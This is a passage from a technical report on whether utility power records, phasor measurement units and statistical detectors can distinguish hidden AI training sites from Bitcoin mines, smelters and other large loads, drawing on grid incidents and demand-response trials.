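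When a large training job crashes, a site's demand could drop by tens of megawatts and return 20 minutes later. A Bitcoin mine usually curtails its load for hours, and a site running many small jobs would lose only a small share of its load at each failure. Frequent, deep drops that end within an hour and occur at irregular times, regardless of weather, would therefore suggest one large training job.

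These tests are plausible, but checking them would require months of 5-minute readings from a site known to be training AI, and utilities rarely have even hourly profiles. Matevosyan and Mai call the lack of representative hourly profiles for large loads "perhaps the most acute gap" for planners who assess whether supply will be adequate.

Operators may also come to schedule these steps to help the grid. Kim (2026), in *Flexible Training Workloads in Large-Scale AI Data Centers for Transient-Stability Support*, proposes that a data centre start or resume training jobs on command just after a power line fault, so that the extra demand stops nearby generators from speeding up and falling out of step with the grid. Kim simulated increases of 65 to 522 MW on a model of the Korean grid, assuming that demand would jump as soon as the order took effect. No site has shown that it can respond this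 way. If some did, sudden rises in demand would partly reflect grid faults, and a verifier would need the grid operator's log to interpret them.

### Does response to price separate mines from AI?

Recent trials show that AI clusters can cut their demand, so a drop in load during a price spike does not prove that a site is a Bitcoin mine. Mines do have more reason to switch off, because an idle AI chip costs its owner much more than an idle mining machine.

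Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested software from Emerald AI on a cluster of 256 Nvidia A100 chips in a commercial data centre in Phoenix. The local utilities asked for a 25% cut from the cluster's average power, held for three hours during peak demand, with 15 minutes to ramp down and 15 to ramp back up. The cluster met the targets on 1 and 3 May 2025. They also replayed a 2020 emergency in California, cutting power by 15% and then by a further 10%, and ran 33 experiments in all.

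The software could save power by capping the power of each chip, pausing jobs, or giving a job fewer chips. With advice from its industry partners, the team had labelled each job by how much slowing its users would be likely to accept, from none to a 50% loss of throughput over three to six hours. Training, including fine-tuning, made up 50 to 90% of each mixture of work, and inference made up the rest. No job slowed by more than its label allowed.

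*Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder trial in London, on 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing 130 kW. Over five days, the grid company National Grid and the research institute EPRI sent 22 requests, some without warning, while jobs started and finished on a schedule that the software didn't have in advance. The cluster met more than 200 power targets.

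| Trial | Size | Workload | Cut | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2025 | 256 chips, about 100 kW at full power | 50 to 90% training and fine-tuning, the rest inference | 25% | 15-minute ramp, held for 3 hours |
| London, emergency requests | 96 chips, 130 kW | Fine-tuning, multimodal training, batch inference | About 30%, and 40% in other tests | 40 seconds, and about a minute |
| London, long requests | Same | Same | 10 to 40% | 2 to 10 hours |
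| Virginia to Illinois | Not stated | Live inference | 10% of traffic moved to the other state | During a winter peak |

These trials used about a thousandth of the power of a 100 MW site and ran many jobs, so the software could slow the flexible ones and leave the rest alone. The London trial ran dozens of separate jobs, although EPRI's *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), a report on that trial, describes AI as "massive, synchronous computational workloads". If one training run fills the site, the operator can only slow all the chips or stop them all. In Phoenix, the pre-training jobs, which are most like a large training run, lost more throughput under moderate power caps than fine-tuning and inference did.

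The size of a drop in load distinguishes an AI data centre from a Bitcoin mine better than its timing does, as long as the AI operator leaves its idle servers switched on. If a 100 MW data centre idled all 77,000 of its H100s, each would fall from about 700 watts to 100, cutting the site's load by 46 MW. With servers and cooling still on, the site would draw about 54 MW. A Bitcoin mine's load falls by 95% or more on a Texas peak afternoon.

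Commercial agreements are already much larger than the trials. CNA's *Google expands utility deals to curb data‑center power use during peak demand* reports that Google's contracts with five US utilities allow up to 1 GW of its data-centre demand to be curtailed at peak times. Terrell, who heads Google's advanced energy programme, explains in *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers* that the company limits or shifts some of its machine-learning work, and that only certain locations can do this. He gives no figures for how often or how deeply any site has cut its demand.

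More sites will probably follow because flexibility can get them connected sooner. Matevosyan and Mai describe a Texas law that offers faster connection to large loads that commit to being flexible. The grid operator for part of the central United States has proposed something similar for customers that accept temporary cuts. According to Broadband Breakfast's *A California Utility, Its Grid Operator and Google on AI Power Demand* (2026), federal regulators have ordered six grid operators to address a class of service for customers that can reduce demand on request. Google, Nvidia and Emerald AI launched a coalition for flexible data centres in September 2026 (Harder, *Tech giants launch flexible-power coalition for data centers*, 2026).

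Cuts of this kind would be rare in the record. Colangelo and colleagues cite research suggesting that the US grid could take up to 100 GW of new data centres if those centres cut their power by about 25% for up to 200 hours a year. Two hundred hours is 2.3% of a year, not far less than 1% as they write, and cuts of that length would lower a site's annual energy use by about 0.6%.

A data center can also cut its metered load without slowing its AI chips. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* mentions a 70 MW testbed where Verrus used equipment other than GPUs to shed load quickly and disconnect smoothly from the grid. Lilly's *NVIDIA And Google Want AI Data Centers To Give Power Back* (2026) notes that members of the new coalition could discharge batteries or run their own generators during a shortage. Training would continue, while an hourly meter would record a drop similar to partial curtailment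 at a Bitcoin mine.

Price response still has some value if the verifier looks at what triggers it. A data centre with a Google-style contract cuts its load when the utility asks, and the utility logs its requests. A Texas mine also cuts its load without being asked, on afternoons that might set the monthly peak. The electricity price at which it shuts down also rises and falls with hashprice, as Majumder found, and an AI company has no reason to follow the bitcoin market. An AI operator posing as a miner could copy the pattern, but it would be expensive, because matching the Texas miners in August 2023 would mean idling its chips for 120 hours in one month.

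Repeated deep cuts that follow hashprice are good evidence of a mine, but a load that never responds to prices could still be a mine if it has a fixed-price contract in a region without peak charges. It could also be a training site, a smelter or an ordinary data centre.

### How utilities have found hidden mines

Utilities have found thousands of concealed computing sites, nearly all of them mines whose operators were stealing electricity or breaking a ban. Malaysia has the largest published count. Its energy ministry told parliament in November 2025 that the national utility, Tenaga Nasional, had found 13,827 premises mining illegally since 2020, costing it about 4.6 billion ringgit ($1.1 billion), or an average of 330,000 ringgit per site. At roughly half a ringgit per kilowatt-hour, the average site would have taken about 660 megawatt-hours, equivalent to drawing 75 kW for a year, which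 is about the load of a shop.

The utility could find such small loads because the electricity they used was unaccounted for. A thief typically connects the machines ahead of the billing meter, so the customer's record looks normal, but a meter at the local transformer still records all the power going out. If the transformer delivers 1,000 kW and the customers' meters add up to 950 kW, the difference is ordinary loss in the wires, but a total of 720 kW probably means someone is stealing. Tenaga Nasional has installed meters at its transformers for this purpose and keeps a database of the owners and tenants of suspect premises. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Malaysian teams also used drones to look for unexplained heat and handheld sensors to check for irregular power use.

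China's state news agency Xinhua reported in 2018 that police in Tianjin had seized 600 mining computers after the local grid company noticed abnormal electricity use. The operators had bypassed the meter. After China banned mining in 2021, some provincial officials also looked for internet addresses that were communicating with mining pools.

Iran relied more on informants. It licensed mining as an industry in 2019, but many miners kept using subsidised power meant for homes, farms and factories. The state power company, Tavanir, offered rewards to people who reported these miners. In June 2021 police found 7,000 machines in an abandoned factory in Tehran. Depending on the model, they would have drawn very roughly 10 to 20 MW.

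Accounts of these cases mention missing energy, tampered wiring, heat, internet traffic and tips. They don't describe anyone recognising a mine from the rhythm of its demand or the shape of its current. Inspectors had little need for that evidence, since they could enter the building once they had an address.

Most of these methods would fail to detect an AI developer that paid its bill, because the electricity supplied would match the electricity billed and the site would look like any other customer with a large, steady load. Heat and informants would still be useful, but internet traffic would help less than it does with mining, because a training run exchanges its gradients over a network inside the building and doesn't have to contact a public mining pool.

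### How far the sceptical case reaches

Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that utility records can find hidden AI sites, especially small ones. They claim that a facility of 100 H100-equivalents, which draws about 100 kW, has no externally distinguishing power signature. At 10 MW, they argue only that the size of a load doesn't identify it as AI.

One assessment rates power monitoring separately for sites that conceal their activity and sites that don't. Without concealment, it rates monitoring as effective at 100,000 H100-equivalents (about 100 MW), partly effective at 10,000 and 1,000, and ineffective at 100. With active concealment, it rates monitoring as only partly effective at 100,000 and ineffective at the smaller sizes. These ratings are judgements based on published figures for data centres and commercial buildings, not on a search of real utility records.

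The number of untraced chips indicates how much load such a search would have to find. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest is traceable too, which leaves on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. At about a kilowatt each, those chips would draw about 1 GW. That could be a hundred sites of 10 MW, which a utility could plausibly investigate one by one, or 10,000 sites of 100 kW scattered among millions of ordinary businesses.

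Satellite images are little help in finding smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every test facility above 10 MW and missed all four below that. The Malaysian mines were even smaller, averaging about 75 kW, but the utility could trace the power they stole. It would not have that clue for an operator that ran 100 AI chips and paid its bills.

The sceptical case is weaker at 10 MW and above, because it rests on a load's size and how flat its daily profile is. Power factor, interruptions, and responses to weather and price could all shorten the list of suspected sites. A verifier might remove the arc furnaces and price-sensitive mines, then check the remaining sites against their connection applications. The final list would include smelters, ordinary data centres and mines on fixed contracts, but it might be short enough to inspect.

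All of this assumes the utility hands over honest records. In an international agreement, the utility may belong to the government under suspicion, which could withhold a site's readings or replace them with a Bitcoin mine's. A verifier could compare the readings with power flow at the nearest substation, but the same government would probably control those meters too. The government could also avoid having to forge records by giving the site its own generators. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own power could make such sites unremarkable.

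## What phasor measurement units and other fast recorders can show

Utilities already watch the grid for oscillations with instruments fast enough to record a one-second cycle, the best known of which is the phasor measurement unit (PMU). A PMU on the line that feeds a site can clearly show the repeating cycle of AI training, but far from the site the signal is usually too weak to detect. Some oscillations that PMUs record near data centres come from the power electronics and have little to do with what the chips are computing.

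### What a PMU computes

Voltage and current on an American power line are waves that repeat 60 times a second. A phasor measurement unit samples them thousands of times a second and fits a smooth 60 Hz wave to the samples from a short window, typically a few cycles. It reports the size and timing of the fitted wave, together called a phasor, with a time stamp from a satellite clock. The time stamps let engineers compare substations hundreds of kilometres apart. Engineers can also calculate a line's active power from its voltage and current phasors.

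Most PMUs on a 60 Hz grid report 30 or 60 times a second. Resolving an oscillation takes more than two readings per cycle, so 30 reports a second can resolve oscillations below 15 Hz, and 60 can resolve those below 30 Hz. For a training run with a cadence of 0.9 Hz, a PMU reporting 30 times a second gives about 33 readings per cycle, which is more than enough.

The fitting process lowers the practical limit. When a load swings at 5 Hz, its current gains two weak components, at 55 and 65 Hz, alongside the main 60 Hz wave. A PMU's filter suppresses components far from 60 Hz, so it removes more of a faster swing. Real filters differ in detail, but a plain average over a tenth of a second would shrink a 0.9 Hz swing by about 1%, a 5 Hz swing by 36% and an 8 Hz swing by 77%. Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations*, tested a commercial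 PMU on oscillations between 5 and 27 Hz, alongside calculations and simulations. They conclude that the filter can make fast oscillations look much smaller than they are, even at a higher reporting rate. They consider PMUs highly effective for oscillations of about 0.1 to 2 Hz, a range that includes nearly every training cadence that engineers have reported.

The same filter removes harmonics, the components of the current at whole multiples of 60 Hz. Harmonics depend on the kind of equipment a site uses, so they are useful to a verifier. Digital fault recorders and power-quality meters keep the waveform itself and can show them.

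Sampling three voltages and three currents 4,800 times a second, at two bytes per sample, produces about 5 gigabytes of waveform data a day for a single line, so fault recorders usually save only a few minutes around an event that triggers them. Chatterjee and colleagues also discuss streaming the waveform continuously, or analysing it inside the substation and sending out only a summary.

### Dominion's 0.40 Hz swing

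The most detailed public record of a data centre's cycling comes from Dominion Energy, the utility that serves much of Virginia. Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) describe in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long Term Data Analysis* how the utility's engineers came across the cycling while investigating what looked like a grid fault.

In July 2025 a 230-kilovolt line went out of service, leaving a single line to supply a group of substations, one of which fed a data centre rated at 100 MW. Power on the remaining line began to swing by 10 to 15 MW. Alarms set at 90% of the line's thermal limit went off intermittently because the control room's slow readings fell at different points in the swing. Dominion's operators reasonably suspected that the outage was causing the swings, since losing a line weakens the local grid and they had seen controllers become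 unstable under those conditions before.

The engineers compared the line's spectrum before and after the outage and found new peaks at 0.40 Hz and its multiples. The swings were almost entirely in active power, whereas the instabilities Dominion had seen earlier often involved voltage and reactive power, which is power that moves back and forth between the grid and a load without doing work.

They then traced the swing to Load 2, one of the data centre's two power connections. Load 2 contributed strongly at each of the first three multiples of 0.40 Hz, while Load 1, the other connection, didn't contribute at all. The two normally share the demand equally, but older records showed that the site had temporarily moved its demand from Load 1 to Load 2 that month.

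A line supplying the area swung almost as much as Load 2, so the engineers couldn't identify the cause from the size of the swing. They compared the timing of power and voltage instead. If a load causes the swing, the local voltage rises when its consumption falls. A load that only responds to a swing from elsewhere tends to consume more when the voltage rises. At Load 2, the voltage rose when consumption fell, which matched the pattern of a source.

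In 24 hours of data around the outage, Load 2's spectrum didn't change when the line went out at about 6:05 pm. The supply line had carried similar oscillations beforehand, and the outage made them larger by forcing all of the power through one route. The data centre had also happened to stop cycling shortly before the outage, so the swing looked new in a short before-and-after comparison.

The swing had no noticeable effect on the nearest power station, a 700 MW plant with four gas turbines. It spread over several lines and transformers at the next large substation, with only a small part reaching each.

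About a year of PMU data, starting when the site first drew power in June 2024, showed that the 0.40 Hz cycle was only one of several. From mid-June to early September 2024 the main frequency was 0.7 Hz, which did not recur. The 0.4 Hz cycle appeared nearly a year after the site started up. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, or one cycle every five seconds. Each pattern lasted at least several days. The peaks near 0.2 Hz drifted continuously in December 2024 but stayed fixed in 2025, and the engineers couldn't say whether the two had the same cause.

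This is good evidence that the site's own load was cycling. It is weaker evidence that the site was training AI, because Mishra and colleagues mention training as a general cause of such swings but never identify this site's workload. Several features fit a series of training runs: the swing was in active power, it had strong components at multiples of its base frequency, as an abrupt two-level cycle does, and it kept one rhythm for days before switching to another. Acceptance tests that run the same benchmark on every new server might produce something similar, as might a large scientific simulation. Asking the customer would be the quickest way to find out, but the engineers call this valuable but impractical for a utility with many data centres.

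The size of the swing doesn't settle the question. By the earlier arithmetic, an 80% drop in chip power would cut a fully occupied site's demand by about 43%, but this site's demand swung by 10 to 15% of its rating. Perhaps only some of the servers were working in step, or chip power fell by less than 80%, or the site was still partly empty.

Only the 0.7 Hz pattern from the first summer falls inside the 0.5 to 1.5 Hz range that Ko and Zhu assume for training. A detector restricted to that range would have missed the main frequency for most of the year, though it might have picked up some of its multiples. An alarm that measured the total energy of oscillations below 8 Hz would have gone off when the line failed and misclassified the event as an instability.

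A year of readings at 30 a second comes to nearly a billion values per channel, which the engineers found too many to process. They instead used a coarser version of the current readings that kept frequencies below 1 Hz, which was enough to show each change of rhythm.

Few outsiders could repeat the exercise, because very few recordings from working facilities are public, as an attendee noted in the Q&A that NASPI (2026) published after a session on PMUs.

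### Oscillations from power electronics

A data centre's power supplies and backup systems use fast electronic controllers to regulate voltage and current. These controllers can interact with each other or with the grid and start to oscillate, much as a microphone howls when it is too close to a loudspeaker. This can happen whatever the servers are computing.

Dominion investigated such a case, which Mishra, Vanfretti and colleagues (2025) date to June 2022. Staff at several substations noticed lights flickering, and the utility found that the voltage around a cluster of data centres had oscillated at about 14.7 Hz for two hours. The oscillation started after four nearby hydroelectric generators shut down at 2:05 am, which probably weakened the local grid. It stopped soon after operators changed the setting of a device that controls reactive power.

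Dominion's storage software had kept only 30 of every 60 PMU readings, so the oscillation's true frequency could have been either 14.7 or 15.3 Hz. A fault recorder happened to save six minutes of the waveform as the oscillation began, which confirmed 14.7 Hz. The oscillation was mainly in reactive power, which flowed outward from the data-centre area. A weaker oscillation at 10 to 11 Hz had already been losing damping. The researchers think that when it became unstable, a controller hit its limits and settled into a steady cycle at the higher frequency. The data centre's owner confirmed that the cause was the input stage of its uninterruptible power supplies (UPS), the battery systems that keep servers running when the grid supply fails.

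The same records also contain a 1 Hz signal that a verifier could easily mistake for AI training, because it appeared beside a cluster of data centres. The voltage had spectral peaks at exactly 1 Hz and its multiples, both before and during the 14.7 Hz oscillation. They came from a brief sag in voltage every second, which grew deeper for about ten seconds in every minute. The researchers suggest that a data centre's working cycle might explain the sags. Training seems unlikely, because the sags stayed aligned with clock seconds and minutes, while the length of a training iteration varies.

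In October 2024, operators in Texas saw 23 Hz oscillations in active power near a large electronic load, and these faded as the load's demand fell, according to Sentient Energy, which sells grid-monitoring equipment. *Replicating Real-World 23-Hz Oscillations Caused by Large Electronic Loads* (Fan, 2026) reproduced a 23 Hz incident in a detailed simulation that closely matched fault-recorder data. A PMU reporting 30 times a second would show a 23 Hz oscillation at a false frequency of 7 Hz, if any of it got through the PMU's filter.

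Accounts of the 49 and 71 Hz oscillations at a Meta data centre, mentioned earlier, differ in date and frequency. Cheerla and Sentient Energy date them to 2017. Shah, in *Data Center Power System Architectures and Modeling Considerations*, gives 2018 and 11 Hz, along with a much faster oscillation of 5 to 10 kilohertz. The lower frequencies probably describe the same oscillation, because an 11 Hz swing in a 60 Hz current produces components at 49 Hz (60 − 11) and 71 Hz (60 + 11). Cheerla and Shah both draw on research that Sun and colleagues published in 2022. The difference in date is unexplained, but it doesn't affect the diagnosis, since Cheerla and Sentient Energy both trace the oscillation to the servers' power supplies. Shah reports that Meta solved the problem in 2020 and now writes limits into its equipment specifications to prevent it.

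| Case | Frequency | Cause | What it reveals about the workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion, 2024 to 2025 | 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 Hz | The data centre's own load cycling | A synchronised job, type unconfirmed |
| Dominion, 2022 | 14.7 Hz | UPS input stage | Nothing |
| Texas, 2024 | 23 Hz | A large electronic load | Nothing |
| Meta, 2017 or 2018 | 11 Hz (49 and 71 Hz in the current) | Server power supplies | Nothing |

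These frequencies lie well above any reported training cadence, but they overlap with the faster ripple that NASPI places at 5 to 59 Hz during the compute phase. An analyst who found a line at 14 or 23 Hz would need other evidence to tell whether it came from a converter or a workload. Converter oscillations tend to start and stop when the grid changes, and Dominion's drifted from 14.8 to 14.6 Hz as the voltage recovered. A workload's ripple should be largely unaffected by such changes. A swing in reactive power also suggests a converter, but this test isn't reliable, because the Texas oscillation appeared in active power.

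### How sites respond to a voltage dip

When lightning or a fallen branch short-circuits a power line, the voltage over a wide area dips for a fraction of a second until switches isolate the fault. Every customer in the area experiences the same dip, and a fast recorder captures how their loads respond.

The way a load's current responds to a voltage dip can, in principle, separate computers from smelters quite well. A server or mining machine's power supply is designed to keep its output constant, so when the voltage falls to 80%, its current rises to about 125%. A smelter's rectifiers are less able to compensate. A smelting cell running at 4.2 volts needs roughly 1.6 volts to drive the chemical reaction, and the rest pushes current through its resistance. If the voltage falls by 20% before the controls respond, the current falls by about a third. Cheerla reports that the current of two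 Texas bitcoin mines rose to 150 to 160% of normal during a dip in June 2025. Electronic motor drives can also hold their power constant, so a rising current doesn't prove that a load is a computer.

If the voltage dip is deep, long or repeated, computing sites stop drawing power from the grid. A data centre typically switches its servers to UPS batteries and then starts its generators, so the chips may keep running while the site's metered demand collapses. Mines generally have no such backup, so their machines stop and restart later, but the two responses can look identical from outside the site.

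Most of the publicly available figures come from a draft white paper by NERC, and Cheerla's review collects them. ERCOT has analysed 32 events since January 2023 in which a voltage disturbance caused it to lose at least 100 MW of load. Of these, 28 involved Bitcoin or other cryptocurrency mines, and none so far has involved a traditional data centre. The largest event that did not involve computers removed 818 MW of motor-drive load.

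Mines were involved in 88% of the events, but much of the difference between mines and data centres may come from the number of mines connected rather than from greater sensitivity to dips. In the earlier ERCOT figures, mining demand was up to 3,700 MW and connected data centres were up to 1,397 MW, so mines made up about 73% of the two together.

In Virginia, where data centres dominate, the losses have been larger:

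| Event | Load lost | Time to return |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 10 July 2024 | about 1,500 MW | hours |
| Virginia, 17 February 2025 | about 1,800 MW | not reported |
| Virginia, 3 May 2025 | about 540 MW | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Virginia, 19 June 2025 | about 1,300 MW | under a minute for much of it |
| Texas, 24 June 2025 (two mines) | 52 MW and 38 MW | 5 minutes for one, 2 hours for the other |
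| Virginia, 22 July 2026 | about 3,800 MW | not reported |

Reconnection times overlap too much to identify a site. A data centre on generators usually can't return to the grid until the generators have run for 20 to 30 minutes, but one that used only its batteries can return within a minute. The two Texas mines reconnected almost two hours apart in the same event. A return within seconds might suggest batteries and so a data centre, but a mine whose machines had never fully shut down could return as quickly.

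Protection settings also make it harder to identify a load from its response to voltage dips. In July 2024 automatic switches kept reconnecting a faulty line, so the voltage dipped six times in about 82 seconds. Many UPS systems count dips and switch to backup after a set number, often three. One data centre in Ohio stayed connected through four dips because its system counted them differently. Some owners have since changed their settings to ignore short or shallow dips, so the same site may respond differently to later ones.

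A data centre can also respond to what other sites do. In July 2026 the first data centres to disconnect in Virginia left the local voltage too high, which caused more to disconnect. A single short circuit, which the grid's equipment cleared correctly, led to the loss of 3,800 MW of load and raised the grid's frequency to 60.092 Hz.

Engineers can't yet model these responses well enough to identify the type of site from a recording. Cheerla found only two studies that compared a standard model with measured dips at data centres, and the model didn't match the measurements in either. In one of them, the simulated current was off by 112% for a deep dip and 22% for a shallow one. Refitting the model to each dip cut the errors to below 10%, but nobody had tested the refitted models on a new event.

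Better information may come from a Level 3 alert, NERC's most serious kind, issued in 2026. The alert sets a minimum standard for how planners model large computing loads. The model it names, PERC1, requires the voltage at which a site stops drawing power, when it starts again and how quickly it ramps up. NERC collects these values from equipment manufacturers and through a questionnaire to operators. Chaudhary and colleagues write that the alert also directs planners to identify vulnerable areas. A verifier with access to the questionnaires would learn a good deal about a site's backup systems, which could expose a supposed mine with batteries for its whole load.

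New rules will also make computing sites respond more similarly to voltage dips. Since August 2026 Texas has required large computing loads to stay connected through specified dips and to recover at least 90% of their demand within two seconds. Mines and AI data centres that comply should both recover almost at once, so recordings of a dip would be less useful for telling them apart.

### Harmonic content

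Harmonics are more useful for identifying equipment than computation. The comparison here is based mostly on how each kind of equipment works, and recordings made with the same instrument at each kind of site would be better evidence.

A smelter's rectifiers draw current in steps. The simplest three-phase design switches six times per cycle and produces harmonics at 5, 7, 11, 13 and higher multiples of the grid frequency. On a 60 Hz grid, the fifth harmonic is at 300 Hz and can be up to about 20% of the main current, and the seventh is at 420 Hz and can be up to about 14%. Smelters connect many rectifiers through transformers that shift their timing slightly, so that the lower harmonics cancel. In a design with 48 steps per cycle, the first harmonics left are the 47th and 49th. The 47th is at 2,820 Hz, above the 2,400 Hz limit of a recorder taking 4,800 samples a second. A smelter's current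 can therefore look quite clean for months, until a rectifier goes out for repair, the cancellation becomes incomplete and some of the lower harmonics return.

Arc furnaces are the easiest loads to recognise. The arc behaves differently in the two halves of each cycle, which produces even multiples of the grid frequency as well as odd ones. The arc also changes from one cycle to the next, so energy appears at frequencies between these multiples. The distortion is strongest during early melting and falls once the scrap has melted. Steelworks install filters that reduce the distortion at the meter but rarely remove it completely.

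Modern server power supplies shape their input current to follow the voltage, and near full load the distortion is usually a few per cent. Their switching produces faint noise at tens of kilohertz and above, which the site's transformers and filters weaken before it reaches the grid. Mining machines use similar power supplies, so harmonics are little help in telling a mine from an AI data centre. Many data centres also put a UPS between the grid and the servers, and the UPS then determines the waveform of the current drawn from the grid, whatever the servers are.

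Harmonics might conceivably show the training rhythm. Distortion tends to make up a larger share of the current when a power supply is lightly loaded, so that share could rise slightly in each communication phase, when the load drops. But an analyst with a waveform recorder at the site would already see the rhythm far more strongly in active power.

### How far away a training run is visible

A verifier without access to the site's own line could still measure the grid's frequency with a small device plugged into an ordinary wall socket. This is one way a foreign government could monitor a grid without the utility's help. The disadvantage is that the frequency depends on every generator and load on the grid.

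The spinning generators store energy, which falls when loads draw more power than power stations supply. A swinging load therefore makes the generators slow down and speed up slightly. If the load's power follows a smooth wave of amplitude ΔP and frequency f, the stored energy rises and falls by ΔP/(2πf). Stored energy is proportional to the square of the speed, so a small percentage change in energy produces half that percentage change in frequency. This gives

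Δf = f₀ · ΔP / (4πfE)

where f₀ is the grid's normal frequency and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. The training run in the worked example has a 17 MW wave at 0.9 Hz. On a 60 Hz grid that stores 150 gigawatt-seconds, roughly what Texas has when few large generators are running, the frequency moves by about 0.6 millihertz (mHz) either side of its average.

Slower cadences have a larger effect, because the energy has longer to build up in each half of the cycle:

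| Cadence | Frequency change from a 17 MW wave |
|---|---|
| 0.9 Hz | 0.6 mHz |
| 0.4 Hz | 1.4 mHz |
| 0.2 Hz | 2.7 mHz |

The international standard for PMUs allows a frequency error of up to 5 mHz in steady conditions, about eight times the size of the training signal at 0.9 Hz. The signal may still be detectable, because it is concentrated in a narrow band while random errors spread across the spectrum. If each reading has a random error of 5 mHz, spread evenly from 0 to 15 Hz, the noise density is 25/15, or about 1.7 mHz² per hertz. With Ko and Zhu's 10% variation in iteration length, half of the signal's variance falls in a band 0.06 Hz wide, at a density of about 1.5 mHz² per hertz, which is roughly equal to the noise. If the random error is 1 mHz, the signal's density in that band is about 22 times the noise density.

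On a grid with ten times the stored energy, the signal shrinks to 0.06 mHz and its density falls a hundredfold, to about a fifth of the better instrument's noise. An analyst could recover some of this loss by averaging readings from many instruments in different places, and a training site ten times as large would recover all of it.

Real movements in grid frequency are probably a bigger obstacle than instrument noise. Millions of loads switch on and off, generators correct for them, and the grid has natural oscillations. In Dominion's 2022 voltage records, the spectrum varied much more from one ten-minute window to the next below 2 Hz than between 2 and 12 Hz. A weak spectral line from AI training would have to stand out against this background. Even if it did, a frequency record from one socket would show only that something on the grid was cycling, not where it was.

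A recorder's location matters more than its quality. At the site's own connection, the 17 MW wave is 17% of the load, so the swing would be obvious within a few cycles even if the PMU's random error in power were 1 MW. Dominion's engineers could also see the data centre's cycle on a heavily loaded line a few substations away.

### When the grid amplifies the swing

The formula above assumes that all the generators speed up and slow down together. In practice, groups of generators can also swing against each other at natural frequencies, often between 0.1 and 0.7 Hz when the groups are in distant regions. A load cycling at one of these frequencies reinforces each swing, so the swings grow.

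How far the grid's swings grow depends on the damping ratio, ζ, which measures how quickly they die out when nothing drives them. At exact resonance, the response is 1/(2ζ) times what it would be if the generators could swing freely, or 10 times with 5% damping and nearly 17 times with 3%.

Chaudhary and colleagues give an example using a standard model of the New England grid, which has a natural frequency near 0.6 Hz. They assume a run on H100 chips that spends 80% of each iteration computing. With 3% damping and iterations of 1.67 seconds, which match that frequency, the run can use at most 66,900 chips without moving the local frequency by more than 50 mHz. At that rate, 100,000 chips would move it by about 75 mHz. The plain formula gives only about 2.5 mHz for the same run. Resonance alone accounts for roughly half of this 30-fold difference, and the chips' position in the smaller of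 the two generator groups multiplies the effect by a further 1.8.

The response builds up within seconds and can also disappear easily. With 5% damping, lengthening the training iteration from 1.67 to 2 seconds raises the safe limit from 111,500 to 423,500 chips. All these limits overstate the danger because they assume that power drops all the way to idle.

Krajacic and colleagues show that the weaker lines at multiples of the cadence can also excite a grid's natural frequency. A run at 0.2 Hz, Dominion's most common rhythm, could therefore disturb a grid that resonates at 0.6 Hz, three times that frequency. A load that strongly excites an oscillation from one place may also hardly affect it from another. Two sites cycling in step can reinforce each other or partly cancel, depending on where they are.

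Ko and Zhu simulated many sites at once on models of the western and northeastern North American grids. Oscillations grew when the sites' cadences were close together, when individual sites were larger and, less obviously, when the sites were farther apart. These results all come from simulations, and in the field case Dominion studied, the grid absorbed the swing without any effect on the nearest generators.

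Resonance would make a training run detectable from much farther away, but a verifier can't depend on it, because grid operators try to prevent it and the site's operator could avoid it by changing the iteration length.

### Finding the source

When an oscillation appears on many PMUs, the strongest reading may be far from the load that caused it. Engineers therefore look at the direction in which the oscillation's energy flows. Under one common approach, the dissipating energy flow method, they multiply the change in each line's power by the simultaneous change in frequency at one end, and add up the products over many cycles:

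W = 2π ∫ ΔP · Δf dt + ∫ (ΔQ/V) dV

The second term does the same for reactive power, Q, and voltage, V. If W keeps growing, energy is flowing into the line from that end. Repeating this for every line gives a map of arrows that lead away from the source. Krajacic and colleagues cite a newer version of the method and one that uses only data, without a model of the grid.

The map can be only as detailed as the network of PMUs. In its 14.7 Hz case, Dominion had no recorder at one of the three data-centre substations, so it had to infer from the flows on either side that the substation played almost no part. In the 0.40 Hz case, it had recorders at all the relevant substations and could trace the swing to one of two connections at a single site. With recorders only at major substations, the arrows might lead only to an area containing a steelworks, several data centres and a converted mine.

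A utility could follow up such a lead by putting a temporary recorder on each customer's line. An outside government with frequency readings from wall sockets would not have the line power measurements that the method requires. It could compare the timing and strength of the swing at different sockets, but near a resonance these comparisons might point to a distant group of generators instead of the source.

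## How well a statistical detector can pick out training

A fast meter at a site's grid connection records a training run's swings clearly, but someone still has to decide which records show training. Dominion's engineers did this by examining one site closely. A verifier watching hundreds of sites would need a rule that a computer can apply to every record, with a known false-alarm rate (the share of innocent cases it flags). *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Tom Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham, develops such a rule, which works very well on simulated data centres. Nobody appears to have published a test of any detector on power measured at the grid connection of a bitcoin mine, smelter or steelworks.

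### Following a line that wanders

The detector follows the spectral line of a training run as it moves, because the cadence drifts as chips slow down and recover. Looking for a tall, narrow peak in the spectrum of the whole record is the simplest way to find a rhythm, but it works poorly for training because the drift smears the peak. Line tracking comes from passive sonar, where it tracks the changing hum of a ship's machinery, and from searches for gravitational waves.

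The detector first cuts a five-minute power record into 36 overlapping 16-second frames, each starting 8 seconds after the one before, and calculates the spectrum of each frame. The result is a spectrogram, a grid of power by frequency and time. A 16-second frame gives one value every 1/16 Hz (62.5 mHz), so the search band of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequencies. Shorter frames would blur neighbouring frequencies together, and longer ones would leave fewer points for following the drift.

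The next step turns the spectrogram into a contrast map:

L = ln S − ln S̃

Here S is the power at one frequency in one frame, and S̃ is the median power across the 23 frequencies in that frame. A contrast of 0 means the power equals the median, and a contrast of 2.3 means it is ten times the median. Because the method compares each frame only with itself, a rise or fall in the site's overall demand doesn't look like a line.

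Finally, the detector searches for the best path through the map, choosing one frequency in every frame. The path's score is

V = (1/N) · max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

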